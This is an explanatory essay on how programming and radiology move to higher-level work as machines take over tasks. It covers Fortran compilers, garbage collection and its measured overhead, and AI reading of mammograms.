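# How professions move to higher-level work when a machine takes over a task: programming and radiology

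## What it means for a profession to move up a layer

A profession moves up a layer when a machine takes over one of its tasks and its members spend the time they save on work that uses the machine's results. Programmers have done this repeatedly since the 1940s. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, did it when digital images replaced film. Artificial intelligence (AI) may now bring larger changes to both professions.

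Memory management is an easy example from programming. A running program constantly creates small pieces of data that it later stops needing. In languages such as C and C++, the programmer must write an instruction to release each piece, and if they forget one in a routine that runs often enough, unneeded data may eventually fill the memory. Java programmers don't write these instructions. Dev.java's *Introduction to Memory Management* explains that a background process, the garbage collector, periodically looks for data the program can no longer reach and recovers the space. The code for managing memory also tended to obscure a program's business purpose, and programmers who no longer write it can attend to that purpose.

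Radiologists had a similar burden when images were on film. In *5 things I don't miss about the bad old days of radiology*, an April 2022 column, Giles Maskell recalls carrying a morning's work from one room to another in disintegrating cardboard folders and searching each folder for the most recent earlier image. Maskell, a former president of the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, learned to read CT scans (X-ray slices through the body) from still pictures on many separate sheets, hung on banks of flickering light boxes. Radiologists today scroll through the slices on a screen.

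### Tasks, layers and contracts

Each of these changes removed a *task*, a single piece of work such as freeing a block of memory or finding last year's film. A *job* is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one worker to do. In the film era, Maskell's job included fetching images, comparing them and dictating a report. In *Expertise*, a study of American occupations over four decades, David Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that each worker must be able to do every task in the occupation that no machine does. They give the example of filing travel receipts, which is no one's profession but which a professional can hardly hand over completely, because only the traveller knows the reason for each expense. When a machine takes over one task in a job, the average difficulty of the remaining tasks may rise or fall.

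An *abstraction* lets people use something through a simple description that hides how it works inside. A computer's file system, for instance, shows people files and folders so they don't have to think about the magnetic disk that holds the bits. A *layer* is a level of work that relies on the level below it through an abstraction. A programmer who saves a file works one layer above the software that assigns it a location on the disk.

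People can only rely on the level below if they know what to expect of it. A *contract* states what a layer will do for its users, clearly enough that they can recognise a breach. Bertrand Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) takes the idea from commerce and illustrates it with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 8 kilograms, the courier owes nothing, but if a proper package arrives after six hours, the courier is at fault. Meyer applies the same two kinds of clause to software. A *precondition* states what the caller must supply and a *postcondition* states what the routine must deliver, so any violation shows which side contains the error. He concludes that when the contract is precise and explicit, neither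 side needs to repeat the other's checks.

People working at a higher layer may still have to understand the one below. This happens when there is a *leak*, meaning that details the abstraction was supposed to hide affect its user. The term comes from *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay by the software developer Joel Spolsky on his site Joel on Software, which states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." Its main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. TCP runs on top of a simpler protocol, IP, which may lose messages, garble them or deliver them in the wrong order. TCP checks what arrives, has missing pieces sent again and restores the order, so the programmer sees a dependable connection. But if the network cable breaks, nothing arrives, and if an overloaded hub drops some of the traffic, everything arrives slowly. The user then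 has to think about cables and hubs.

He wrote that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning", because programmers must know what an abstraction hides to fix a leak competently. High-level tools let them get a lot done very quickly, until one day a leak takes two weeks to fix. An employer who wants someone to write mostly in a high-level language therefore cannot hire someone who knows only that language.

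Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes an objection that Spolsky's law is too dogmatic, because software for arithmetic on very large whole numbers behaves the same whatever multiplication the processor has built in, and because nobody could maintain a large program without abstractions. The arithmetic example holds for results, but speed still depends on the processor, and Spolsky counts slowness as a leak. The objection does show how broad the law's words "to some degree" are, since they cover both a layer that leaks once in ten years and one that leaks every week. Most of a profession could forget what lies beneath the first layer but not the second, so its training would look quite different in each case.

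### When workers stop checking

A task is *machine-solved* when a tool does it reliably enough for workers to stop checking each result. Freeing memory is machine-solved for most programmers, who do not check each of the garbage collector's decisions. Reaching that point took time as well as engineering. According to O'Reilly's *Understanding Garbage Collection*, Java's collector met considerable hostility at first, partly because the language gave programmers no way to control it, but very few application developers would now argue for managing memory by hand.

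A program can outperform people on a test without the task being machine-solved. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program misreads one scan in a hundred and the average radiologist misreads two. If the program's one error looks just like its ninety-nine correct answers, a radiologist must read all hundred scans to catch it, so the program saves no reading time. A hospital could instead accept the one error, as it previously accepted two, but that is a decision about responsibility, which the hospital must still make even when the program has the better test score. An average error rate is also not a contract in Meyer's sense, because it guarantees nothing about an individual scan.

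Checking a machine's work can take more time than the machine saves. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that software for detecting and prioritising findings can slow radiologists down because they have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real.

Sometimes a developer can divide a task so that one part can safely be left to a machine. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European clearance for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Most European screening programmes have each mammogram read twice, and Vara estimates that about 97% of the examinations turn out normal. Anything the system does not find clearly normal still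 goes to at least one radiologist (Pixel Magazine, 2026, *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*). The clearance permits screening programmes to stop having radiologists read clearly normal mammograms, but the task becomes machine-solved only where programmes do so.

### The claim and the ways it can fail

In *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, in Communications of the ACM, the software engineer Siddhartha Rai makes the hopeful argument that AI only moves engineers to a higher level of abstraction. Early programmers managed memory and tuned loops by hand, Rai recalls, and most of their successors moved to languages such as Java while a minority stayed with low-level work. Rai expects AI to divide programmers in a similar way. A model can write a standard sorting routine, but someone still has to specify which records to sort, by which field, where the data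 are and what form the results should take.

That account combines three claims that need not all be true together: the machine takes over the task, workers shift their time to tasks that use its output, and the profession survives.

The first condition is not met where people still check every result. The radiologists Langlotz describes have gained a tool and an extra task, but they work at the same level as before.

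A machine can take over a task without moving people to higher-level work. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Among stock and inventory clerks, computers took mostly the tasks that had needed some expertise and left people with the lower-level work of counting, stocking and weighing. Less expert workers could now enter the occupation. Employment rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while average real hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

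Computers took over mostly the simpler tasks of bookkeepers and accounting clerks, such as routine recording, and left the problem-solving that needs specialised knowledge. The work moved up a layer and its average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, but the number of people doing it fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Autor and Thompson attribute the fall to the smaller pool of people qualified for the harder work. They concede that customers may instead have had all the bookkeeping they wanted, which would have different implications for other professions.

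Other occupations are left with no higher-level work to move up to. In *New Technology and Professional Work*, Stan Lester (2020) names telephonists and typists as workers whom technology replaced by achieving the same end in another way. Maskell used to dictate radiology reports onto cassette tape for someone else to transcribe, and speech recognition has since given radiologists an alternative. This spared radiologists a nuisance but took away the central task of a typist's job. Whether "the profession moved up" therefore depends on whose jobs one counts, since the same machine may move one occupation to higher-level work and eliminate another.

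Once a machine has taken over a task, a profession may move up, with enough higher-level work for most of its members; shrink, with such work for only some of them; or disappear. Lester describes four scenarios on a rough continuum. Three of them, which he calls transformation, major disruption and atrophy, correspond closely to these outcomes. The fourth, minimal impact, applies to professions in which machines cannot take over much of the work. In his view, whether a profession is transformed or loses jobs depends chiefly on whether enough work that machines do not do can replace the work they have taken.

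### Programming that kept its name

Programmers have some reason to expect the first outcome, because people have announced the automation of their work many times. David Parnas reviewed that history in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), a set of essays he submitted when he resigned from a panel on the computing for a proposed American missile shield. One essay deals with "automatic programming", the hope that people would write only a *specification*, a statement of what a program must do, and the computer would find the program. Parnas observed that the phrase had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

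In an early paper on automatic programming, written in the 1940s, Saul Gorn concluded that it was feasible. Programmers at that time punched holes in paper tape themselves. Gorn's system would let them write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the holes. Later programmers would call this system an assembler and regard writing for it as about the most laborious kind of programming. "Automatic programming" then came to mean systems that produced machine instructions from languages such as FORTRAN and ALGOL. Each time, the machine took over what had counted as programming, and "programming" came to mean higher-level work.

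Parnas explained that a specification which describes an algorithm, a step-by-step method, is itself a program, so whoever writes it is programming. He was much less confident about specifications that state only the desired result. He wrote that computers usually turned these into "woefully inefficient" programs, and he did not believe the approach would be practical for systems with limited computing capacity and strict deadlines. He added that people also make mistakes in writing such specifications. AI systems that write code from requests in ordinary language often receive no algorithm, which is the case Parnas doubted. His history is therefore good evidence about the tools up to 1985 but weaker evidence about these AI systems.

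### Delegating to other people

Radiologists can also free up time by handing tasks to other staff rather than to a machine. In a September 2023 column, *An ugly new word for today's clinical radiologists*, Maskell uses the term "taskification" for breaking a complex professional role into smaller tasks that people with less training and lower pay can do. Long ago, a radiologist in his department gave every injection of contrast, the fluid that makes structures inside the body stand out on a CT scan. The department then trained non-medical staff to do it. Maskell gained many hours for the more complex parts of his role but lost an occasional useful conversation with a patient, and he judges the effect overwhelmingly positive.

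When radiologists hand injections to other staff, a person still does the work and the hospital still pays wages for it, so the profession has not moved up a layer, although the radiologist's diary alone would suggest that it had. Someone has to leave other duties to give the injections, and the hospital must also pay for training, assessment and keeping skills current. The new person may find the injections repetitive once they are separated from their clinical purpose, and may take less care over them. Radiologists lose the skill surprisingly fast, which can equally happen when a machine takes over. But a machine can do the task without a second worker for each result, whereas taskification, in Maskell's experience, consistently requires more staff than planners expected, "unless or until the particular task can be performed by a machine".

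## How compilers took over the writing of machine code

Before 1954 almost all programming consisted of writing the individual instructions that a computer carries out. In the late 1950s programmers handed this work to a machine. By the autumn of 1958 one program, IBM's Fortran compiler, was producing more than half of the instructions for the roughly 66 computers it was written for. Most programmers today rarely look at the instructions their programs turn into.

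### Machine code, assembly language and compilers

A processor can carry out only a fixed set of small operations, such as adding two numbers or copying a number from one place in memory to another. *Machine code* represents each operation, and the memory location it uses, as a number. On the IBM 704, a large scientific computer announced in 1954, every instruction was 36 binary digits long. *Assembly language* replaces the digits with names and short codes like Gorn's CLA, but the programmer still has to choose every instruction.

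A *compiler* accepts statements in a higher-level language and chooses the machine instructions itself. *Evolution of Compilers* (Jensen, 1966) explains that an assembler generally deals with each instruction separately, while a compiler also uses the structure of the whole problem.

Suppose an engineer wants to multiply A by B, add C and store the result as Y. In Fortran, short for "formula translation", this takes one line:

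`Y = A*B + C`

The 704 needs four instructions to do the same thing:

| Assembly instruction | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| LDQ A | copies the number stored at A into a register, a small store inside the processor |
| FMP B | multiplies it by the number stored at B and puts the product in another register, the accumulator |
| FAD C | adds the number stored at C to the accumulator |
| STO Y | copies the accumulator's contents to Y |

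If A, B and C hold 2, 3 and 4, Y ends up holding 10. To produce these steps, a compiler has to determine that the multiplication comes before the addition. Peter Sheridan wrote this part of the Fortran compiler, which turned each formula into a list of operations, each with the quantity it applied to and its place in the order.

### What programming cost in 1954

IBM started the project because programming was expensive. John Backus recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that he proposed it to his manager in late 1953 and then led the team. At that time a computer centre usually spent at least as much on its programmers as on the computer, and a quarter to a half of the computer's time went on debugging. Backus puts programming and debugging together at "as much as three-quarters" of operating cost, which is the total if programmers and computer each take half the budget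 and debugging takes half of the computer's time. Computers were getting cheaper, so that share would rise.

The team set its goal accordingly. In their 1957 paper on the finished compiler, *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues wrote that they had expected to reduce coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the previous work.

Suppose a job costs 100 units, 75 for programming and debugging and 25 for running the program. If a compiler cuts the 75 to 15 but its programs take 20% longer to run, the 25 becomes 30 and the total falls to 45. The compiler's programs could take more than three times as long to run as hand-written ones before the total rose back to 100.

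### The programmers who objected

Many programmers opposed the idea. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus describes them as a priesthood "guarding skills and mysteries far too complex for ordinary mortals". They wanted simple aids for their clerical drudgery, but responded with hostility and derision to plans to open programming to more people. J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a compiler for algebraic formulas running by January 1954, but other programmers almost entirely ignored it.

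Backus was a party to this dispute and calls his recollections "definitely biased", but they have some support from the other side. When he looked back on the project at a 1978 conference (*Transcript of Presentation*), the chairman, JAN Lee, introduced him and admitted having been one of those who resisted.

The objectors also had a serious argument that no machine could write efficient code. Backus reports that the early systems for "automatic programming" slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. In the illustrative calculation, a fivefold slowdown raises the running cost from 25 to 125, so the total is 140 even if the programming cost falls to 15. Programmers also knew from experience how hard it was to organise a program's loops, the sections it repeats, and they had heard enthusiasts describe clumsy systems as having almost human abilities. They therefore had good reason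 to doubt IBM's promises until the compiler existed.

### Making the output fast enough

The 704 itself made the problem harder. Earlier computers had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with the decimal point in any position. They did it with long sequences of simpler instructions, which took up most of their time, so a compiler could handle everything else inefficiently without slowing programs much. The 704 had floating-point circuits that were about ten times faster, so inefficiency elsewhere mattered more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program on an earlier computer spends 90 seconds on arithmetic and 10 on other work. If a compiler doubles the time for the other work, the program takes 110 seconds instead of 100. On the 704, the arithmetic takes 9 seconds, so the same doubling makes the program take 29 seconds instead of 19.

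The team believed that if Fortran's programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, its acceptance "would be in serious danger". Halving the speed in the illustrative calculation still leaves a large saving, with a total of 65, but some programs ran for so long that running them was the main expense. If programming costs 25 and running costs 75, a compiler that cuts the programming cost to 5 but doubles the running cost raises the total from 100 to 155. Backus said in 1978 that efficient code was essential for the big problems of the aerospace industry, the 704's principal customer. The team also had to persuade people who expected it to fail. Backus and Heising recall in *FORTRAN* that the team wanted to avoid embarrassing comparisons with hand-written code even in unusual cases.

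Much of the effort went into tables of numbers, which scientific programs step through constantly. Suppose a table has 100 rows and the computer stores it one column after another. To find the entry in row I and column J, a simple compiler would multiply J by 100 and add I every time. A good programmer would notice that the next entry in the same row is 100 places further on and just add 100 to the last address. The Fortran compiler analysed the whole program to find where it could do this, looking for tables whose row or column number changed in regular steps under a DO statement, Fortran's command for repeating a group of statements.

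The 704 kept such positions in three *index registers*, and moving numbers in and out of these took time. One part of the compiler wrote the program for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers. Another part simulated running the program many times, choosing randomly at each branch, to estimate which sections would run most often. A third then fitted the program to the three real registers, placing most of the moves in sections that seldom ran. Backus writes that other compilers did not match its optimisation of loops and tables until the middle and late 1960s.

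The compiler took longer to build than the team expected. In late 1954 the team told customers it would be ready in about six months, and they kept giving the same estimate until they finished in April 1957. The translation was also slow. According to Backus and Heising, the compiler took about a minute to translate a program consisting only of the word STOP, and then produced about 100 instructions a minute. One early program took 20 minutes to compile, 10 of them spent arranging index registers that the program did not use. This was the new layer's *overhead*, the extra resources it used compared with doing the task directly, and users incurred it each time they corrected a mistake and compiled again.

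### What early users measured

Backus and colleagues' 1957 paper describes a programmer who took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual and wrote a program of 47 Fortran statements in four hours. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging, and would not have produced an appreciably faster program. The team warned that a single example chosen by a system's own developers is seldom a good measure of the system.

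Better evidence comes from General Motors' research laboratories, which compared costs over a large set of programs. George Ryckman supervised the computer there when Fortran arrived. He reports in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that programming and coding in Fortran took between a fifth and a tenth of the effort that assembly language had required, excluding the time spent formulating and analysing the problem. The total cost of people and computer time, including repeated compiling, fell by a factor of two and a half, compared with 2.2 in the illustrative calculation.

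The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, kept careful records of programming both by hand and with Fortran. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reports that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran. He adds that the programs were about as long as hand-written ones and that users found them about as fast. The finding on speed matters most because it removed the main argument against compilers.

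Use of Fortran spread quickly. Within eight months it accounted for 40% of General Motors' load on its 704. In April 1958, more than half of 26 surveyed organisations with a 704 used Fortran for most of their problems. When asked in 1978 why a sceptical audience had accepted it so fast, Backus replied that "mainly it was economics" (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).

### Why people stopped checking

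At first, people read the compiler's output. In 1956 the team found some of the results so strange that it suspected errors, but after careful study it concluded that they were correct. Ryckman says it was "great sport" at General Motors to scan the instructions and either marvel at the compiler or question whether its output made sense. Backus and Heising write that the computing community inspected the programs, found them acceptable and gradually used the system more.

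Inspecting a hundred programs does not prove that the next one is correct. Programmers could still reasonably stop, because four conditions held.

IBM's 51-page reference manual of October 1956 defined Fortran by describing each of its 32 kinds of statement, so a programmer could look up what a statement should do. This gave the compiler a contract in Meyer's sense. If a statement broke the manual's rules, the programmer was at fault, and if a correct statement gave the wrong result, the compiler was. People now make requests to AI coding agents in ordinary English, which has no such manual. In 1966 an American standard defined Fortran independently of any one company, and the British Computer Society (1972) told its members how a committee was voting on changes to it.

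Compiling the same statements again produced a program that did the same thing. The random choices in the compiler's simulation affected only how it used the index registers, so they could change a program's speed but not its answers. A programmer could also test a compiled program on cases with known results, keep the punched cards and run them again on new data without recompiling. If translations of the same statements could give different answers, a successful test of one would give little assurance about the next.

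Programmers could trace errors to the Fortran they had written. The compiler listed statements that broke the rules and gave the type of error. For mistakes in reasoning, a programmer could add PRINT statements and compare the intermediate results with hand calculations to narrow down the fault. The programmer who wrote the 47 statements got wrong answers on the first run and found the mistake from the printed results, without looking at the machine code. Reading the machine code would have been hard, because many instructions did not belong to any particular statement, and the same DO statement might produce several groups of instructions in one program and none in another.

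Fortran only partly met this condition at first. The team predicted in 1954 that Fortran would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", so they provided few aids for finding errors. The first compiler reported a missing parenthesis as a "nonzero level reduction", which beginners could not understand. A second version in 1958 gave clearer messages.

Finally, many users were finding the compiler's faults, and after April 1957 they reported them by telegram, letter and telephone from all over the country. Hal Stern, a member of the team, passed each problem to whoever had written that part of the compiler, then sent correction cards to every organisation that used it. Correcting a hand-written program improves only that program, but a correction to the compiler improved every later translation at some sixty sites. As more people used the compiler, any one programmer became less likely to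 be the first to meet a particular fault.

Under these conditions, dealing with an occasional compiler fault when it appeared was less work than reading a thousand machine instructions for every 47 statements, so the compiler did not have to be perfect. By 1966, Control Data's *FORTRAN Reference Manual* listed the machine instructions as one of several outputs a programmer could ask for.

Programmers who cared about speed still had to know which statements the compiler handled well. A loop written with DO ran efficiently, but an equivalent loop built from other statements ran less efficiently. At General Motors, programs of more than 300 to 400 statements were usually too expensive to compile and test, partly because the 704 could not run long enough without an error. The 1958 version of the compiler largely removed this limit by letting programmers compile a large program in separate pieces.

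### What programmers did with the time

Two years before Fortran's release, Grace Hopper, another pioneer of compilers, gave a talk titled *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (Hopper, 1955). She divided a computing job into analysis, programming, coding, debugging, running and evaluation, and said that the computer could not assist with analysis. Fortran took over most of the coding and made debugging easier, but people still had to decide what to calculate, choose a method and judge the results.

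Programmers also used some of the time they saved to attempt larger problems. Ryckman says General Motors' savings came to mean less in practice because programs became larger and more complex, so nobody could compare them directly with the old ones. In 1958 people were using Fortran to write programs that proved theorems in geometry and played chess. The geometry program was expected to need about 16,000 machine instructions. Some of the people involved told Backus that such work would be virtually impossible if they also had to handle the complexities of machine code.

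People who were not professional programmers did some of this new work. One of the team's aims was to let engineers and scientists write programs themselves, and courses of one to three days were enough to get people without computer training started. General Motors had 15 to 20 full-time programmers, who received more requests than they could handle, so it trained other staff, who then did much of the Fortran work. The compiler moved programmers to higher-level work, and it also let people who used to ask them for help do part of their former job.

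The change of job title from "coder" to "programmer" is weaker evidence. Hopper recalled that the people who programmed the Mark I computer in the 1940s were called "coders" because the word "programmer" had not yet arrived from England. Backus thought the new word caught on because it sounded more prestigious, just as janitors came to be called custodians.

### Who still reads machine code

Some people still worked below the level of Fortran. The 1958 version allowed programmers to write part of a program in assembly language where Fortran was inconvenient or slow. *IBM's Systems Manual for 704 FORTRAN and 709 FORTRAN* (1960) described the compiler's inner workings, in response to what IBM called a "long standing, much-pressed request". The compiler's own developers needed this knowledge most. Sheldon Best, who had written the part that assigned index registers, returned to MIT before it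 fully worked, and two colleagues had to study and diagram it before they could finish debugging it.

In a 1965 briefing for managers, cited in a blog post by Haldar, the computer maker Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still produce more efficient code than a compiler for COBOL, a language for business programs. But Honeywell questioned how many such programmers an average organisation could find, or even needed.

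Today mainly specialists read machine code. Compiler writers read it to check their own work. Developers of operating systems and small devices read it when they need exact control of the hardware, and some programmers of video and cryptography software still write short sections by hand for speed. Security analysts read it because malicious software seldom comes with its source code.

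## Automatic memory management and what it costs

An early Fortran programmer stated the size of every table in the program, so the compiler could reserve the memory in advance. Many later programs could not work this way, because nobody can know beforehand how long a document will become or how many customers will visit a website. Such programs allocate memory while they run. In C, the programmer must decide when each piece can be reused, while in Java, C#, JavaScript and many other languages a garbage collector does this.

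Fortran's users found its programs about as fast as hand-written ones, but garbage collection has a larger overhead. It takes a noticeable share of the processor's time and often needs several times as much memory as manual management. For years, few people measured this overhead.

### Freeing memory by hand

These four lines of C store a name and print it:

```c
char *name = malloc(20);   // reserve 20 bytes
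strcpy(name, "Ada");       // store some text in them
printf("%s", name);        // print the text
free(name);                // give the 20 bytes back
```

The function `malloc` takes a block from an area of memory called the *heap*. The variable `name` contains a *pointer*, the address where the text begins, rather than the text itself.

If the programmer leaves out the last line, the program has a *memory leak*, which means it keeps memory that it will never use again. This has little to do with Spolsky's leaks in an abstraction. A server that leaks only 20 bytes per request and handles 1,000 requests a second loses about 1.7 gigabytes a day.

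If the programmer instead puts `free(name)` before the line that prints, the variable still holds the old address after the program has released the block. The variable is now a *dangling pointer*. The program may still print "Ada", because nothing has overwritten the text yet, so testing can miss the mistake. Later another part of the program may receive the same 20 bytes, and the line will print that part's data. If the program writes through the dangling pointer, it damages the other data, and an attacker who can influence what the block contains may be able to take over the program.

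Avoiding one of these errors makes the other more likely. A programmer who fears dangling pointers will free memory late or not at all, and one who fears running out will free it early. Deciding when to free memory is easy in four lines of code but hard when several parts of a large program, written by different people, hold pointers to the same block. No part can safely free the block without finding out whether the others have finished with it.

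### McCarthy's erasure problem

John McCarthy met this difficulty in 1958 while designing Lisp, a language for artificial intelligence research, on the same IBM 704 that the Fortran team had used. Lisp programs work on lists. Each entry took one of the computer's 36-bit words, which held two 15-bit addresses, one leading to the item and the other to the rest of the list. Lists could therefore share an ending. If a program had the list (A B C) and built (D B C), both could use the same words for B and C. When the program had finished with (A B C), it could erase the word for A but not those for B and C, because (D B C) still used them.

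IPL, an earlier list language, left such erasing to the programmer, as did the extension of Fortran that IBM used for its geometry program. In *History of Lisp*, McCarthy (1979) recalls wanting an alternative in the summer of 1958, when he was working out how to differentiate algebraic expressions. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives of its parts, so the definition could refer to itself and stay very short, but it left abandoned lists behind at every step. McCarthy disliked the idea of cluttering an elegant definition with instructions to erase them.

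One alternative was to keep a *reference count* with each word, the number of places that pointed to it, and erase the word when the count reached zero. But two 15-bit addresses left only six bits in each word, in separate parts of it, so reference counts seemed infeasible without drastically changing how Lisp stored lists. George Collins later used them on a computer with 48-bit words.

McCarthy chose to let the program abandon memory freely until none was left. The system would then find everything the program could still reach and reclaim the rest. Another attraction was that he could put off writing the garbage collector, since people were running only toy examples at that stage.

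McCarthy described the method in little more than a page of *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I* (1960). The system began with about 15,000 free words of memory. Each collection took several seconds, so unless it recovered at least several thousand words, the program would spend most of its time collecting. McCarthy called the process "reclamation" in the paper, and explained in a 1995 footnote that the group already said "garbage collection" but that he had "chickened out" of printing it.

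Ideally a collector would reclaim every object that the program will never use again, but no general procedure can identify them all in advance. Goodman, in *Origins of Garbage Collection*, credits McCarthy with the rule that collectors still follow, which lets them reclaim only objects that the program can no longer reach from its variables. A collector that follows this rule never creates a dangling pointer, but it may keep objects that the program will never use again.

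### A collection by hand

McCarthy's method is now known as *mark and sweep*. Suppose a program has two variables, `patient` and `report`, and its memory has room for six objects and is full. `patient` points to object A and `report` points to object D. When the program tries to create a seventh object, garbage collection begins.

| Object | Points to | Marked? | After the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
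| A | B | yes, from `patient` | kept |
| B | nothing | yes, from A | kept |
| C | D | no | free |
| D | B | yes, from `report` | kept |
| E | F | no | free |
| F | E | no | free |

In the marking phase, the collector starts from the variables. It follows `patient` to A and marks it, then follows A's pointer to B and marks that. B points to nothing, so the collector returns to the variables, follows `report` to D and marks it. D also points to B, which is already marked, so the collector stops there. On the 704, the mark was a minus sign on the word.

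In the sweep, the collector goes through all six places in order. It removes the marks from A, B and D and adds C, E and F to the list of free places. It frees C even though C points to an object in use, because nothing points to C.

With reference counting, the system would have freed C as soon as the last pointer to it disappeared and its count fell to zero, without waiting for memory to run out. But E and F point to each other, so each keeps a count of one and is never freed, although the program can reach neither. Early Lisp did not allow such cycles. Modern programs contain many of them, so a system that counts references must also trace occasionally or leak some memory. Counting also adds work whenever the program changes a pointer. *Low-Latency, High-Throughput Garbage Collection (Extended Version)* (Zhao, Blackburn and McKinley, 2022) describes ways to remove most of this work by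 comparing pointers only at intervals and ignoring the changes in between.

Most collectors today are *generational*. Most objects, like the intermediate lists in McCarthy's differentiation, become garbage soon after the program creates them. A generational collector therefore puts new objects in a small area, the nursery, and collects it often. It moves the few survivors to an older area, which it collects much less often. To avoid searching the older area each time, it must keep a record of any old object that points into the nursery, so the compiler adds a few instructions, called a *write barrier*, wherever the program stores a pointer.

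### Trading memory for time

A simple collector does its work only when memory runs out, so a larger heap means fewer collections. Let L be the amount of *live* data, which the program can still reach, let H be the size of the heap, and suppose that both stay constant. Marking takes time in proportion to the live data, so one collection costs cL, where c is the cost of tracing one unit. It leaves H − L free, and the program can allocate that much before the next collection. Ignoring the sweep, the cost for each unit allocated is therefore

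cL / (H − L)

With 100 megabytes of live data, the formula gives:

| Heap | Allocated between collections | Cost per unit allocated |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MB (1.5L) | 50 MB | 2c |
| 200 MB (2L) | 100 MB | c |
| 300 MB (3L) | 200 MB | c/2 |
| 500 MB (5L) | 400 MB | c/4 |

Enlarging the heap from 150 to 200 megabytes halves the overhead of garbage collection. Halving it again takes another 100 megabytes, and a third halving takes another 200. As the heap shrinks towards the size of the live data, the overhead rises without limit.

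The sweep changes this somewhat, because it visits the whole heap. In a message to a mailing list for the Haskell language, Malcolm (2011) gives the work of mark and sweep as proportional to (H + L)/(H − L). This is 3 when the heap is twice the size of the live data, 2 at three times and 1.5 at five times, and it never falls below 1. Some collectors avoid the sweep by copying the live objects into an empty half of the heap and abandoning the other half. Their work is proportional to L/(H/2 − L), so they cannot run when the heap is only twice the size of the live data, but their work approaches zero as the heap grows.

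Appel (1986) noted in *Garbage Collection Can Be Faster Than Stack Allocation* that a programmer who frees memory by hand must do something for every object, whereas a copying collector never touches a dead one. He calculated that, with enough memory, allocating and collecting add less than one instruction for each cell of memory. If tracing a live cell takes ten instructions, for example, tracing takes less than one instruction per allocated cell when the heap, counting both halves, exceeds 22 times the live data.

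Few computers have 22 times the memory their programs need. The formula also treats memory as free, although it costs money and other programs may need it. *Principles of Memory Management in Java* (2026), a talk by Oracle's Java team on Inside Java, considers whether Java uses too much memory or other languages use too little. The formula shows that the answer depends on the relative prices of memory and processor time, so no single answer holds in every case.

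### An oracle that frees memory

To measure the overhead, researchers would like to run the same program with and without a garbage collector. This is difficult in Java because Java programs contain no instructions to free memory. In *Quantifying the Performance of Garbage Collection vs. Explicit Memory Management* (2005), Hertz and Berger found a way to add them. They ran each program once and recorded when it last used each object and when the object became unreachable. In a second run, a simulator used this record, which they called an oracle, to free each object at the right moment. The simulator did not count the time spent consulting the record.

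A real programmer would free an object sometime between its last use, when freeing it becomes safe, and the loss of the last pointer to it, when freeing it becomes impossible. Hertz and Berger tested both extremes. Freeing objects as early as possible rather than as late as possible reduced memory use by at most 15% and hardly affected the running time, so the programmer's assumed skill made little difference to the comparison.

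They tested eight programs and five collectors on a simulated 2-gigahertz processor. The best collector, a generational one, matched the speed of explicit freeing when it had about five times as much memory. With three times as much it was 17% slower on average, and with twice as much it was nearly 70% slower. When the heap did not fit in physical memory and the operating system had to move parts of it to disk, the collector ran about ten times slower than explicit freeing.

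As the heap grew, the slowdown shrank faster than the simple formula predicts. Hertz and Berger found that this collector's overhead was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the heap size, and suggested that a larger nursery gives objects more time to die before the collector processes them. They also acknowledged that the programs were written by people who expected a collector. Someone writing in C would have organised them differently, and the experiment could not measure how much that would have mattered.

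These results are dated, because processors, programs and collectors have all changed since. Cai, Blackburn and colleagues (2021) add in *Distilling the Real Cost of Production Garbage Collectors* that the results depend on how accurately the simulator imitated a real processor.

### Estimating the cost on real computers

Cai and colleagues wanted to measure the work of unmodified collectors on ordinary computers. This is difficult because a collector's work is spread through the whole program. The work done in pauses, when the program stops and only the collector runs, is easy to measure. The rest, which includes the write barriers and any work the collector does while the program is running, is harder to measure.

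Their solution was to run the same program with several collectors, subtract the pauses from each total and take the smallest remainder as an estimate of what the program would need with no collector at all. For a database program called H2, three of Java's collectors gave these results, in billions of processor cycles:

| Collector | Total | In pauses | Remainder | Overhead, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
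| Serial | 108.12 | 2.75 | 105.37 | 4.1% |
| Parallel | 108.33 | 4.46 | 103.87 | 4.3% |
| Shenandoah | 218.72 | 0.03 | 218.69 | 110.6% |

The smallest remainder is 103.87, so Serial's overhead is at least 108.12 − 103.87 = 4.25 billion cycles, or 4.1%. These are minimum figures because the baseline still includes some of the Parallel collector's work, such as its write barriers. Pause times can be misleading about overhead. In the table, Shenandoah has by far the shortest pauses, yet it more than doubles the processor's work.

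The full study covered five collectors in OpenJDK 17, a version of the most widely used system for running Java. When the heap was 2.4 times the minimum each program needed, garbage collection added, depending on the collector, at least 7% to 82% to the elapsed time and at least 6% to 92% to the processor cycles, averaged over 16 programs. At six times the minimum, the worst collectors still added 23% to the time and 34% to the cycles. Cai and colleagues concluded that garbage collection is "by no means a solved problem".

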